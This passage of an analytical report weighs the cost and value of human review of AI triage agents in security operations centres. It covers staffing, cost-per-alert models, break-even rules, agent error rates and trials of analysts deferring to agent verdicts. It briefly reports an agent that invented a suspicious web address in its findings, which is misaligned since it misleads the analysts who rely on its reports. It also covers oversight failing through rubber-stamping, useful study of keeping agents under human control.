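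Advertisements for people who might review an agent's work are declining too. CyberSN groups security analysts with the engineers who run defensive tools, and their combined share of postings fell from 47.1% in 2023 to 41.5% in 2026. Postings for security analysts fell by 11.3% between the second and third quarters of 2026. Meanwhile the share for governance, risk and compliance grew from 9.4% to 14.8%, much of it for privacy and cybersecurity lawyers. A company's failure to find a lawyer who understands data protection adds to the general "cyber shortage", but doesn't affect whether the company can staff a SOC.

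Job postings are an imperfect measure. An employer without the budget to hire won't advertise, even if its team is short-handed, and a posting doesn't show whether anyone took the job. The totals also depend on what counts as a cybersecurity job. CyberSN counted 353,368 postings for 2023, little more than half of CyberSeek's total for the 12 months to the middle of that year. Still, postings would probably not be at a four-year low if employers were competing harder and harder for analysts.

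Pay is another check on whether analysts are scarce, though a weak one. In ISC2's 2025 survey, 20% of respondents had received no raise in the past year, 57% had received between 1% and 9%, and 20% had received more. Employers desperate to keep scarce staff would probably have offered larger raises, but the figures cover all security roles, and ISC2 gives no comparison with other professions.

Forecasts give the scarcity argument more support. CompTIA's *Key employment metrics, market insights and the impact of AI revealed* (2026) projects that jobs for US cybersecurity analysts and engineers will grow more than three times as fast as overall employment over the next ten years. CompTIA sells certifications as well, and its projection is uncertain because AI agents are already changing the work. If the projection is right, employers will need far more people than today, and hiring may become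 harder again.

### First-line reviewers are the easiest to hire

Scarcity also varies sharply with experience. SANS asked which level was hardest to recruit for and how long vacancies at each level took to fill, though 18% of respondents found all levels equally difficult to recruit for.

| Experience | Named as hardest to recruit | Filled within three months | Took six months or more |
|---|---|---|---|
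| Entry level (0–2 years) | 4% | 63% | 10% |
| Junior (2–5 years) | 6% | 43% | 20% |
| Mid-level (5–10 years) | 23% | 22% | 33% |
| Senior (10–15 years) | 22% | 14% | 55% |
| Expert (over 15 years) | 27% | 13% | 52% |

The last two columns leave out vacancies that took three to six months to fill and organisations that had not hired at that level (23% for experts). Even so, most organisations find a beginner within three months, while more than half need at least six months to find someone with ten years' experience.

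Tier 1 analysts, who are generally the easiest to recruit, could check the alerts an agent closes. Approving containment usually requires Tier 2 or above, where the case for a shortage is more convincing, but a SOC isolates far fewer machines than it closes alerts. Sellers that require approval only for containment have therefore kept the approvals that need scarce staff and dropped the ones that Tier 1 analysts could give. Closures are so numerous that this makes sense as a way to save money, but it is hard to explain by a shortage of analysts.

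SANS also reports that SOC and security analysts lead role reductions, which is further evidence against a shortage if it means employers are cutting these jobs. Among organisations reporting changes to roles, 32% named these analysts, ahead of threat intelligence analysts at 26% and incident responders at 22%. But these figures may not measure job cuts, since the chart's title refers to roles where AI is "changing task composition", and 39% of respondents answered "none". Only 16% of organisations named a smaller headcount among AI's main effects on their teams (18% in the accompanying chart), while 49% named less time spent on manual analysis. The safest reading is that AI changes analysts' work more often than it removes their jobs.

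Hiring quickly also does not guarantee a competent reviewer. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Insights on Entry-Level Cyber Workforce Preparedness*, produced with the College Board, finds that employers generally think well of their entry-level hires but struggle to find candidates who combine technical knowledge, experience and communication skills. It also reports that 85% of cybersecurity decision-makers consider most students unprepared, but that figure refers to people straight out of high school, so it is weak evidence about university graduates or people who move over from IT support.

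Employers have also made entry-level jobs rare. Only 7.3% of the defensive postings CyberSN counted in 2026 were entry level. *Security Management* reports that more than 30% of respondents to ISC2's 2024 survey had no entry-level staff on their team. These jobs may be easy to fill partly because so many beginners compete for so few of them. An employer that hired many more beginners would have to train them, and 60% of SANS's respondents named lack of time as an obstacle to training. The senior staff who would train them are also the hardest to recruit.

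Analysts have usually learned the job by working through routine alerts. SANS warns that automating this work may leave the industry short of experienced people, though it presents this as an emerging hypothesis. ISC2 members seem to share the concern. In ISC2's *AI pulse survey 2026* (2026), 62% did not believe that AI had reduced the need for foundational skills. James Lyne, SANS's chief executive, said at the RSA Conference that if beginners stay away because they expect AI to replace them, "we won't have seniors and experts later". A SOC that drops its first-line reviewers on the grounds that analysts are scarce could therefore help to create a real shortage of experienced analysts, who would be the hardest to replace.

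## What does it cost for a person to review an agent's work?

Vendors usually compare the price of an agent with a person's cost per alert, which is what a team spends to reach a verdict on one alert. Published estimates for a person mostly run from about $20 to $45, compared with roughly $1 to $10 for an agent. But the human figures are for a full manual investigation, and approving an agent's finished work is a much smaller job. The cost of that job depends mainly on how many decisions there are and whether someone must be on duty at all hours to make them.

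### D3 Security's model of a human investigation

D3 Security's *Agentic SOC Triage Economics* (2026) sets out the cost comparison in more detail than most vendors do, and it publishes its assumptions, so anyone can redo the arithmetic. D3 sells an agent product called Morpheus. Its model takes a SOC that receives 1,000 alerts a day and begins with an ideal in which an experienced analyst spends about 1.2 hours on each:

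1. The alerts take 1,200 hours of work a day.
2. An analyst manages about six productive hours in a shift, so the SOC needs 200 analysts.
3. Each analyst has a loaded cost (salary plus benefits and overheads) of $125,000 to $150,000 a year, so the team costs $25 million to $30 million.
4. Spread over 365,000 alerts a year, that is roughly $70 to $80 an alert. Spread over the hours worked, it is $57 to $68 per productive hour.

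D3 accepts that no company has ever paid for this. For its realistic baseline, it keeps the hourly rate but cuts the time to between 20 and 40 minutes, which it calls the industry standard for a proper Tier 1 investigation. That comes to about $20 to $45 an alert, or $7.3 million to $16.4 million a year. D3 puts the cost of rival agents at $9 to $10 an alert and of Morpheus at $0.97.

The $57 hourly rate is too low. At $125,000 a year per analyst, it implies about 2,190 productive hours, or six hours a day, 365 days a year. D3 says its 200 analysts cover weekends and leave, but the calculation allows for neither. If an analyst instead works about 225 days a year, allowing for weekends, holidays, illness and some training, the productive year is 1,350 hours and each hour costs $93 to $111. An ordinary investigation then costs $31 to $74, and the ideal SOC needs about 324 analysts.

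Correcting this error would help D3's case, because it raises the cost of people relative to agents. Figures from a competitor also suggest that the original rate was low. Dropzone AI, which sells an "AI SOC analyst", estimates that a human analyst can investigate about 4,000 alerts a year at 25 minutes each, or about 1,667 hours of work. It quotes an average US salary of $134,000, which works out at about $80 an hour and $33.50 an alert before benefits and overheads.

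D3 then proposes three tests a finance department might apply to an agent's price, but two of them don't support its argument. In the scale test, D3 warns that a $9 agent would cost about $33 million a year at 10,000 alerts a day, more than the 200 analysts. But those analysts handle only 1,000 alerts a day. Handling 10,000 would take 2,000 analysts, and under D3's own assumptions, ordinary human triage at that volume would cost $73 million to $164 million a year. On D3's figures, people cost two to five times as much as the $9 agent at any volume.

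Under the budget test, an agent should cost less than the two to three analysts it frees, or about $360,000 a year. For a SOC with 1,000 alerts a day, that is about $1 an alert, just above D3's own price. But two or three analysts working 1,350 hours each could never have investigated all 365,000 alerts a year, because they would have had only 27 to 40 seconds for each. If buying an agent frees only two or three people, the company was leaving most of its alerts uninvestigated, so it wasn't spending most of the $7.3 million to $16.4 million of labour that the agent "displaces".

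Most teams that receive 1,000 alerts a day probably can't investigate them all. The SANS (2025) survey of SOCs describes a baseline team as having ten full-time staff. If all ten only triaged alerts, at 30 minutes each, they would get through about 74 a day. An agent that investigates 1,000 a day would mainly cover alerts the team never investigated, so it would save far less on existing payroll than the cost-per-alert comparison implies.

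The remaining test requires a tenfold return, which D3 calls the strict end of what finance departments expect. At D3's hourly rate, an agent can cost at most $2 to $4.50 per alert to pass. At the corrected rate, the limit rises to between $3.10 and $7.40, so the rivals' $9 price still fails, but by a smaller margin.

D3 Security's *Cost Savings or Freed Capacity?* points out that a system with 99% accuracy and 10,000 alerts a day would get 100 verdicts wrong every day with nobody to catch them, and it does not conclude that a SOC can do without people. At the 98% accuracy that D3 claims for Morpheus, a SOC with 1,000 alerts a day would have 20 wrong verdicts a day.

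### What an agent's investigation costs

The published prices for agents differ about tenfold, partly because they count different things.

Elastic compared two designs on its own alerts. One was a single general agent with a library of 14 "skills", sets of instructions that it chooses when to load. The other was a fixed workflow that sends each alert to specialised agents whose instructions already include the method of investigation. A Windows alert cost $3.42 with the general agent and $0.69 with the specialised ones, a ratio of about five. The 5.7-fold difference that Elastic advertises is in tokens, the units of text for which model providers charge.

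The general agent costs more because it takes more steps to decide what to do, and each step sends the whole conversation so far through the model again. In a smaller test on four alerts from Mac computers, the general agent made an average of 12 calls to the model and the specialised agent made four. The specialised agent was also more thorough, tracing which program had launched the suspicious one in all four cases, while the general agent did so in two. Elastic warns that the samples are small, and its estimate for the general agent on Windows alerts rests on a handful of runs. The figures also leave out the cost of the engineers who build and maintain the agents and the analysts who read the results.

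RunReveal, a vendor that has run more than 50,000 investigations and related tasks, reports a similar range in *What do the tokens in an AI SOC cost?* of $1 to $3 per investigation, typically about $2. This covers only the model's fee, while Elastic's figures also include a small charge for running agents on its platform. RunReveal describes a SOC in which a small number of analysts still review the agents' findings, but it doesn't price their time.

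Customers pay list prices several times higher. Dropzone AI offered up to 4,000 investigations a year for $36,000, which is $9 each. Prophet Security charges $50,000 for 5,000 investigations and $10 for each one after that, according to AWS's *Agentic AI SOC Platform*, a listing on Amazon's cloud software marketplace. These prices must also cover software, support and profit. D3 calls its $0.97 figure "our own cost per alert" in one document but treats it as the customer's bill in the other, and it publishes no breakdown.

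Dropzone also claims that a company with 8,000 extra alerts a year could hire two analysts or buy one AI analyst for about a tenth of the cost. But the brochure's limit is 4,000 investigations per AI analyst, so the company would need two, for a total of $72,000. That is still much cheaper, at a little over a quarter of two $134,000 salaries.

Some vendors have moved away from charging per investigation. *DropZone AI Pricing 2026* (2026), by the competitor UnderDefense, reports that Dropzone raised its starting price from about $24,000 in 2024 to $36,000 in 2025 and then stopped publishing prices. According to Dropzone AI's *Pricing*, the fee now depends on the size of the customer's organisation. Under such a contract, an extra investigation adds little or nothing to the customer's bill, but each human review still takes an analyst's time.

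Some prices are spread over every alert received, however little work most of them need. AWS charges less than a tenth of a cent for each security finding that its incident response service receives, so 300,000 findings a month cost $169.82. The fee covers monitoring, triage, AI investigation and access to engineers, but most findings presumably never need a full investigation. It would therefore be meaningless to compare this price with D3's $20 to $45 and conclude that people are tens of thousands of times more expensive than software.

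### How long an approval takes

D3 Security's *What Is Cost Per Alert?* defines cost per alert as the cost of bringing one alert to a "defensible disposition", a verdict that the team can justify. Most of that cost is the time an analyst spends gathering evidence. When an agent has already gathered it, the person approving the work only reads the result and decides. Approval should be priced by the time this takes, so $20 to $45 greatly overstates its cost.

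In an account of its own SOC, Elastic says a manual investigation takes 30 minutes and its agents finish one in under three. Analysts then open the finished case and decide what to do with it.

There is little good evidence on how long the remaining human work takes. Dropzone's brochure for managed security providers says that its product cuts an analyst's time per alert from 15 minutes to three and raises each analyst's daily total from between 30 and 60 alerts to between 150 and 300. Three hundred alerts at three minutes each would take 15 hours, so the higher totals appear to have been calculated from the time saved per alert rather than measured. *FinOps for SecOps* (Chaudhary and Jagadeesh, 2026), written for Google Cloud, says that agents can turn a 30-minute chore into a "near-instantaneous validation step", but doesn't give a time for that step. It also advises companies to run manual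 and agent-led triage side by side for two to four weeks, which would at least give each team its own numbers.

Elastic's experience suggests that review time depends on how much analysts trust the agent. Elastic found that when its agents' verdicts were right only about 60% of the time, reading a summary took longer than triaging the case by hand, and analysts stopped reading the summaries. The team then gave the agents more context, such as the instructions attached to each detection rule and the reasons analysts had given for closing similar cases, and accuracy rose to 92%. Analysts can now close a case in seconds with one button in Slack.

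An analyst can read a two-sentence summary in a few seconds, but can't check the evidence behind it in that time. The button also affects measured accuracy, because Elastic compares the agent's verdict with the analyst's reason for closing the case, and the button fills in the closure notes. An analyst who clicks it without checking the evidence therefore raises the agent's accuracy score.

A careful review could take much longer. One of Chuvakin's colleagues at Google Cloud thought that reviewing a task took only slightly less mental energy than doing it. If that is true of ambiguous alerts, examining them properly before approval might take half as much effort as an investigation, or more. Three minutes is a reasonable middle assumption for routine verdicts.

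### A worked example

The following example uses D3's volume of 1,000 alerts a day and a rate of $100 per productive hour, near the middle of the corrected range. It assumes that a full investigation takes 30 minutes and checking an agent's verdict takes three. It also assumes that the agent proposes 20 containment actions a day and that a person takes ten minutes to approve or reject each one. The last two numbers are illustrative, and a real SOC could have far fewer actions to approve.

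| What people do | Decisions a year | Cost per decision | Cost a year | Full-time analysts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate every alert | 365,000 | $50 | $18.25 million | 135 |
| Check every verdict | 365,000 | $5 | $1.8 million | 13.5 |
| Approve containment only | 7,300 | $16.67 | $122,000 | 0.9 |

Approving containment costs 150 times less than investigating everything. A containment decision takes longer than a verdict check, but there are 50 times fewer of them. A vendor that compares the $18.25 million with the price of its agent has shown that the agent should do the investigating. The comparison doesn't address whether a person should approve the agent's decision to take a server offline. In this example, approving those decisions takes less than one analyst's working year.

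The case for checking every verdict is less clear-cut, but review still costs far less than a full human investigation. If the agent costs $0.97 an alert, a three-minute check brings the total to $5.97, compared with $50 for a human investigation. The company keeps about 90% of what it would save with no human check.

But few companies were paying for full human investigation, so they will compare the cost of review with their existing budget. Checking every verdict takes 13.5 analysts, more than SANS's entire ten-person baseline team, so the claim that people cannot review everything is correct for a SOC of that size with 1,000 alerts a day. Cheaper agents wouldn't help, because at these prices the human check already costs five times as much as the agent's investigation. As agents get cheaper, human review becomes a larger share of the total cost and a more obvious target for savings.

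The total annual cost is also proportional to the time per check, rising from about $608,000 at one minute to about $6.1 million at ten. A manager trying to stay within budget will therefore be tempted to shorten reviews, but people may then approve verdicts without examining them.

If a new detection rule produces many harmless alerts, reviewers have more verdicts to check. The number of containment actions they have to approve needn't change much, because an agent that recognises an alert as harmless has nothing to contain.

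A small organisation may have little to save by removing human review. The Western Australian Government's *Baseline for Security Operations* considers organisations with 50 to 200 staff and two or three incidents a day that need investigation. It allows about 15 minutes for each incident, or roughly 120 hours a year, and puts an outside provider's basic analysts at about A$200 an hour. Having people fully investigate every incident therefore costs about A$24,000 a year. Some sorting has already happened, because these are incidents rather than raw alerts. Even so, an organisation of that size can't plausibly claim to have too many decisions for people to make.

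### What it costs to have someone on duty at all hours

The $122,000 for containment approvals covers only the minutes an analyst spends deciding, not the time spent waiting for requests. That waiting time is the best support for the cost argument. An agent may ask to isolate a server at 3 a.m. on a Sunday. If a person must approve the action before the attack spreads further, someone has to be at work then, even if no request comes.

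A person who works 225 eight-hour shifts a year covers 1,800 of the year's 8,760 hours, so staffing one seat around the clock takes about 4.9 people. At D3's loaded cost of $125,000 to $150,000 per person, the seat costs $608,000 to $730,000 a year. If the seat's only work is approving 20 containment actions a day, each approval costs $83 to $100, about five or six times the cost of the ten minutes it takes.

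Other estimates of staffing are similar or higher. The online *SOC Budget & Staffing Guide* assumes 1,670 working hours a year and gives 5.25 people per seat. UnderDefense (2026) gives a bare minimum of 4.2, ignoring leave, and a realistic number of five to six. It estimates that staff alone cost $500,000 to $1.08 million a year. Expel's *How much does it cost to build a 24×7 SOC?* recommends at least 12 people, because with eight, an illness or a holiday can leave someone alone on shift. Both companies sell outsourced monitoring and gain if an in-house team looks expensive. Expel's point about lone shifts is still sound, because a single approver who is ill, asleep or in the bathroom can hold up an urgent action.

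Twelve people at D3's loaded cost would come to $1.5 million to $1.8 million a year, or $205 to $247 per approval at 20 approvals a day. But that team could do much more than approve 20 actions a day, and the cost per approval depends heavily on what else the staff do. The table below keeps the assumptions of ten minutes per approval and 4.9 people per seat.

| Arrangement | Approvals a day | Yearly cost to one organisation | Cost per approval |
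|---|---|---|---|
| Two people on every shift, approvals only | 20 | $1.2–1.5 million | $167–200 |
| One person on every shift, approvals only | 20 | $608,000–730,000 | $83–100 |
| One person on every shift, approvals only | 2 | $608,000–730,000 | $833–1,000 |
| Ten organisations share one seat | 2 each | $61,000–73,000 | $83–100 |
| One person on every shift, approvals only | 100 | $608,000–730,000 | $17–20 |
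| One person on every shift, who does other SOC work between approvals | 20 | $113,000–135,000 | $15–19 |

The last row includes only the cost of the time spent on approvals. That is the fair figure for a SOC that already has analysts on duty all night to investigate alerts and respond to incidents, because dropping the approval step would save some minutes of their time but the company would still pay for the seat. The company would save the cost of the whole seat only if it were also willing to have nobody on duty, which would leave nobody to handle the cases the agent can't resolve.

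Human review costs much more for a company without a night shift. Ordinary office hours make up about 2,080 of the year's 8,760 hours, so roughly three quarters of the cost of a round-the-clock seat goes on nights and weekends. A firm that closes its SOC at six would have to hire three or four more people to approve an agent's actions overnight. Such a firm may be able to afford overnight coverage only by letting the agent act alone, at least for actions that are easy to reverse.

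Approving containment takes a lot of staff time because someone has to be waiting to do it. Closed alerts rarely need someone waiting because the day shift can review them, although an attack that the agent missed would have a few more hours to run. Reviewing them still takes a lot of staff time because there are so many.

Filling the seat with more approvals lowers the price of each one but makes requests wait. If requests arrive at random and each takes ten minutes on average, a standard queueing formula for one person gives:

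average wait = 10 minutes × b / (1 − b)

Here b is the share of time the person is busy. At 20 approvals a day, b is about 0.14 and a request waits less than two minutes. At 100 a day, b is about 0.69 and the average wait is about 23 minutes, even if the person never takes a break. The seat that looks cheapest per approval is therefore too slow for the urgent cases that justify staffing it at night. To get both short waits and a low cost per approval, a team has to give its reviewers other work that they can drop when a request comes in.

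Managed security providers share analysts across many customers. *In-House SOC vs SOC-as-a-Service*, published by the vendor Consilien, puts the price of shared round-the-clock monitoring at $60,000 to $300,000 a year. That is $7 to $34 for each hour of the year, compared with $69 to $83 for a company to staff its own analyst seat. The two aren't equivalent, because a shared analyst may be busy with another customer when an alert arrives.

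Prophet Security sells human review of its own agent's work on similar terms. Its *Prophet AI Watchtower* describes a team that reviews the agent's malicious and inconclusive verdicts at all hours. *You're Paying MDR Prices for Analysts You Never See*, also from Prophet Security, estimates the price of this team at half the value of the customer's contract for investigations. If that ratio holds at the list price, a customer with 5,000 investigations a year would pay $25,000 on top of its $50,000 contract. Assuming one investigation in ten ends in a malicious or inconclusive verdict, the extra fee comes to $50 per reviewed verdict. The customer would get round-the-clock reviewers for about a twenty-fifth of the cost of its own seat, but nobody would review the "harmless" verdicts, which are the most numerous.

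Whether an approval is worth its cost depends on the mistakes it prevents. Suppose one in every 100 containment actions an agent proposes is wrong, and the reviewer catches every wrong one. At $83 to $100 per approval, the step saves money if a wrong action would cost the business more than about $8,300 to $10,000 on average and delaying the other 99 does no harm. At $17 per approval, the threshold is $1,700, and an hour's outage of a shop's ordering system could easily cost more than that. If the reviewer catches only one wrong action in ten, both thresholds rise tenfold.

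## What does a human reviewer catch?

Vendors' cost comparisons usually leave out the mistakes that a review prevents. Once those count, an approval pays when

cost of the review < p × q × L

Here p is the chance that the agent's decision is wrong, q is the chance that the reviewer notices, and L is the loss if the error goes through.

The containment approval discussed earlier costs $16.67 per review. If the agent is wrong 8% of the time and the reviewer notices half of its errors, the reviewer stops one error in every 25 reviews. Those reviews cost about $417, so approval saves money when an error costs more than that. If the reviewer notices only 5% of the errors, stopping one takes 250 reviews and the threshold rises to about $4,170.

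The rule flatters reviewers slightly because it ignores the correct decisions they reject. If an analyst refuses to isolate a server that an attacker really controls, the approval step has caused the loss. A fuller version adds that cost to the price of the review:

cost of the review + (1 − p) × r × D < p × q × L

In this version r is the share of correct decisions that the reviewer rejects and D is the loss from each rejection.

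### Why a wrong closure and a wrong containment cost different amounts

The loss from a wrong containment is fairly easy to estimate, because these mistakes surface quickly and the team can reverse them. If wrongly isolating an order server costs a shop $1,000 an hour and the team takes two hours to reconnect it, the loss is $2,000. At an 8% error rate, it is worth paying $16.67 per approval for a reviewer who notices half of the errors, but not for one who notices 5%.

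Wrongly closing an alert often does no harm, because the attack fails or another alert exposes it. In the test by Tsegai and colleagues, the attacker's scanning of a website set off 220 of the sampled alerts. An agent could have closed 40% of those and still passed more than 100 to analysts. But only two alerts came from the attacker gaining administrator rights, and an agent that closed both would have hidden the most dangerous part of the attack.

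A few wrong closures lead to serious breaches. *WARDEN* (Zane, 2026), a master's thesis on a triage agent, cites IBM's estimate that the average data breach costs $4.4 million. If one in 100 wrong closures led to a breach of that size, the average loss per wrong closure would be $44,000. The true proportion is unknown, so any estimate of L for closures is much less certain than one for containment.

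Researchers often give detecting attacks and dismissing false alarms different weights when they score agents. *SIR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for incident-response agents, gives detection three times the weight. That suits an agent that can only escalate alerts. If the agent can also isolate machines, acting on a false alarm can stop the business from operating.

### How often agents are wrong

Surveys show that many teams run into AI errors, but they don't measure the error rate. SANS Institute (2026) surveyed 536 security and IT practitioners, and 63% reported significant shortcomings when AI detects or responds to threats, up from 45% in 2025. The full report, *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026), shows that the share using AI in their security strategy rose from 50% to 78% over the same period, so wider and heavier use may explain part of the rise in reported shortcomings.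 When asked how often an AI tool had sent their team in the wrong direction in the past year, 32% of practitioners said never and 22% said more than ten times.

The survey didn't ask how many decisions the tools had made. Eleven mistakes would be an excellent record over 100,000 alerts but a poor one over 100. Many teams couldn't work out the error rate themselves, since only 25% track the share of real threats their AI catches, while 45% track savings in time and cost. Companies that sell AI security products sponsored the survey, and Bromiley works for one of them, Prophet Security, so the people behind it had little reason to exaggerate AI's failures.

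Tests on alerts with known answers give error rates, but these vary widely. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 classified 98 of 100 alerts correctly and missed two of the 50 attacks, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet classified 96 correctly and missed none. On a second set of 35 alerts, which contained only five attacks, Claude's accuracy fell to 88.6% and it missed one attack. The five common designs in Tsegai and colleagues' test did far worse, and the weakest missed 70% of the attack alerts.

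Tsegai and colleagues also read the records of 6,235 investigations to see why. Each agent started with a single alert and had to decide what to search for in the logs. When its searches found nothing, it tended to treat that as proof that the alert was harmless, even though it may have searched for the wrong thing. One common design, ReAct, chooses each search after reading the result of the last. It dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when no search returned a record, compared with 30.3% when at least one did.

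Asking an agent to check its own work made its verdicts less accurate. One design changed 95 verdicts on review, correcting 16 and making 79 wrong. The researchers' own design instead gives the decision to a separate "judge" agent, which corrected 31 wrong proposals without reversing a correct one. So a second opinion can help even when it doesn't come from a person, though this result comes from a single recorded attack. The five common designs all ran on GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, and newer models may do better. The judge design also scored well with a much smaller open model, which suggests that how the investigation is organised matters a great deal.

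In the break-even rule, p is the share of closures that are wrong. It can be tiny even when an agent misses many attacks, if attacks are rare. The best of the five common designs closed about 1,110 alerts, 91 of which belonged to the attack, so p was roughly 8%. But almost a fifth of the sampled alerts came from the attack, whereas Tsegai and colleagues describe confirmed compromises as a negligible fraction of a working SOC's alerts. The next table applies the miss rates from their test to a queue in which one alert in 1,000 is an attack. It assumes that a check costs $5, as in the earlier example, and that the reviewer notices half of the errors.

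| Agent | Attacks among alerts | Closures that are wrong | A check pays if a wrong closure costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best common design | 18% | 8.2% | $122 |
| Design with a separate judge | 18% | 0.7% | $1,450 |
| Best common design | 0.1% | 0.04% | $25,000 |
| Design with a separate judge | 0.1% | 0.003% | $320,000 |

When attacks are rare, having a person check every alert an agent closes is hard to justify on cost unless a missed attack is very expensive. This supports vendors who let agents close alerts without review. Their case is weaker if the agent misses far more attacks in the customer's network than in the vendor's tests, and a team that doesn't track missed attacks can't know whether it does.

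None of these tests measures how often an agent proposes the wrong containment, and the nearest evidence is about verdicts. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tests an agent that Microsoft, Bono's employer, sells for judging emails that staff report as suspicious. Bono writes that Microsoft measured the agent's precision and recall at close to 80% on large samples, so about one in five of its "malicious" verdicts is wrong and it misses about one in five malicious emails. If a containment action followed each malicious verdict, p would be about 20%, and a $16.67 approval by a reviewer who notices half of the errors would pay for itself once a wrong action cost more than about $167.

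An attacker might also raise the error rate on purpose. *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (Enriquez, 2026) examines how attackers could manipulate automated response into disrupting a company's operations. An error rate measured on ordinary alerts would understate that risk.

Human analysts make these mistakes too. *SIR-Bench* estimates that Tier 2 analysts detect roughly 85–90% of attacks and dismiss 70–80% of false alarms. Fuchs (2026) writes in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* that many organisations leave nearly half of their alerts uninvestigated. An agent that misses 40% of attack alerts is worse than a competent analyst, but it may be no worse than not investigating alerts at all.

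### What analysts do with an agent's verdict

In May 2026, ISC2 surveyed 856 security professionals who use AI at work. In the resulting report, *Rethinking AI's Impact on Cybersecurity Roles* (2026), 63% said they had spent more time over the past year reviewing or validating AI output, and 65% said they had spent more time deciding when to trust it. These figures do not show whether respondents checked each item more carefully or had more items to check.

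ISC2 also reports that 89% have seen AI recommendations lead to incorrect outcomes at their organisations, but the figure comes from a question about who is held accountable when an AI-recommended action goes wrong. The 89% are everyone who didn't answer that they had yet to encounter such a case, and some of them may have been describing their employer's policy rather than an actual incident. In the same survey, 24% said their employer often or very often expects them to act on AI output without fully understanding how the AI produced it, and another 40% said this happens sometimes. People in that position can hardly be checking the AI's reasoning.

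*SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025), from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, reports an experiment in which 148 participants investigated two alerts with or without Dropzone AI's product. The first alert was about public access to cloud storage and the second about failed logins. Participants with Dropzone reached the right conclusion 97% of the time on the first alert and 85% on the second, compared with 68% and 63% for those without it, and they finished 45% and 61% faster. The completeness of investigations fell by 29% from the first alert to the second without AI and by 16% with it. The Alliance attributed the drop to fatigue, but the alerts were of different kinds, so the second may have been harder to document. The experiment shows that a good agent improves analysts' answers, but it provides little evidence about whether they notice when the agent is wrong.

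Bono's trial tested that directly. He randomly assigned 167 outside analysts to three groups, and each analyst judged 25 reported emails. One group of 52 had no AI. A second group of 56 saw the agent's verdict, a short explanation and a note on the agent's typical accuracy. The remaining 59 received the emails in the agent's order of priority but didn't know an AI was involved. Since the agent had judged all 93 emails correctly, Bono created errors by reversing some verdicts and attaching plausible explanations. Each queue contained two planted errors, a false alarm and a missed threat. Pay depended on both speed and accuracy. The paper labels its times as seconds, but they add up only if they are minutes. On that reading, analysts took about two minutes an email.

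| Agent's verdict | Analysts without AI who reached the same verdict | Analysts who saw the verdict and agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correct | 82% | 88% |
| Harmless, correct | 65% | 86% |
| Malicious, planted error | 48% | 54% |
| Harmless, planted error | 17% | 46% |

Analysts who saw a wrong "harmless" verdict were nearly three times as likely to miss the threat as analysts working alone. For "malicious" verdicts, the differences were small and could be due to chance. Bono concludes that analysts weren't accepting the malicious verdicts without checking them, but each analyst saw only one planted false alarm, so the trial could have missed a moderate effect.

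He also supports Microsoft's practice of letting the agent close emails it judges harmless, arguing that analysts would mostly agree with it. Skipping those emails accounts for most of the productivity gain, which he puts at up to 6.5 times as many threats found per minute. The gain falls to about threefold if the agent is 80% accurate and a fifth of the emails are malicious. But analysts who saw the wrong "harmless" verdicts still caught 54% of the threats. That is useful protection, though analysts without AI caught 83%.

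His figures also allow an estimate of the fuller break-even rule, which counts the correct decisions that reviewers reject. Suppose analysts review 100 malicious verdicts, of which 80 are right, the accuracy that Bono gave them. At his rates, they would overturn about nine of the 20 false alarms and about ten of the 80 real threats. The number of mistakes would barely change, but missed threats would replace some of the false alarms, and Bono's scoring treats a missed threat as four times as serious. If they reviewed 100 harmless verdicts, of which 95 were right, they would catch about three of the five threats and wrongly flag 13 harmless emails. That would be worthwhile if a missed threat is more than about five times as serious as a false alarm.

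By this arithmetic, checking the harmless verdicts does more good than checking the malicious ones, the reverse of what Bono recommends. The estimate leaves out the cost of the analysts' time and depends on how many of the emails are malicious. It also comes from people judging prepared files who could not phone the recipient or search the logs, so a SOC's own reviewers may overturn fewer correct verdicts.

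### A university SOC's approval rates

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) offers a rare record of what analysts do at work rather than in a trial. The researchers built an agent for a university's SOC over 14 months, during which two of them worked shifts there as analysts. The agent could search logs and draft a report but couldn't change anything, and analysts chose when to use it. The researchers compared its drafts with the reports that six experienced analysts filed on 108 tickets.

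The analysts reused some or all of the draft text on 91% of the tickets but kept the agent's verdict on only 67%. The approval rate depended on the verdict:

- They kept all 38 "harmless" verdicts.
- They kept 22 of the 30 "malicious" verdicts and changed seven to harmless and one to uncertain.
- They kept 12 of the 40 "uncertain" verdicts and changed 26 to harmless and two to malicious.

Much of what the analysts added was local knowledge. Of the 26 uncertain cases they closed as harmless, 15 concerned a service for making a private computer reachable from the internet. The alert looked suspicious, but the analysts knew that students at the university regularly use such services. Of the seven cases that the agent labelled malicious and the analyst labelled harmless, the researchers count only one as a clear mistake by the agent, which mistook a malware sample listed in the alert's reference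 notes for one found on the machine. The other six were judgement calls. The analysts made 36 changes, 34 of which made the verdict less serious, and some of these changes may have been errors, since nobody investigated the tickets independently.

The analysts approved every harmless verdict, which is hard to interpret. The agent may have been right every time, or the analysts may have deferred to it, as many of Bono's did. Even if the agent got 5% of such verdicts wrong, it would get 38 in a row right about one time in seven.

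At least one analyst was reading closely enough to ask where a suspicious web address came from, and discovered that the agent had invented it. The address appeared in neither the alert nor any search result. The analysts may have been more careful than people who must use an agent every day, because they had volunteered to use an experimental tool that their managers hadn't formally approved.

### Rubber-stamping

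Opponents of requiring approval for every action argue that a careless reviewer costs money and catches almost nothing. *Approval Fatigue Is Quietly Breaking Your AI SOC*, from the vendor Secure.com, describes an analyst six hours into a shift who has approved 38 sound requests and approves a harmful 39th because it looks like the others. Secure.com would let agents take low-risk, reversible actions without approval, block clearly dangerous ones, and ask a person only about the cases in between. The company sells agents that work this way and gives no measured approval rates.

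It also claims that an approval step is broken if analysts approve nearly everything. That doesn't follow, because if an agent is right 98% of the time, a perfect reviewer would approve 98% of its decisions. Telling careful reviewers from careless ones requires cases where the agent is known to be wrong, like the ones Bono planted.

Human-factors research supports the general worry. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reviews studies in which people follow bad advice from automation and overlook problems it failed to flag. Explanations can make people rely on AI too much, but they help when checking an answer is easier than working it out. People rely on AI less if they must decide before seeing its answer. The university's experience fits the point about easy checking. Its analysts were reluctant to accept the agent's written account of its findings, even when it was correct, but they used the agent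 much more after it began attaching screenshots of the sources, which a text-only model couldn't have made up. Only three tickets predate the change, so the comparison is weak.

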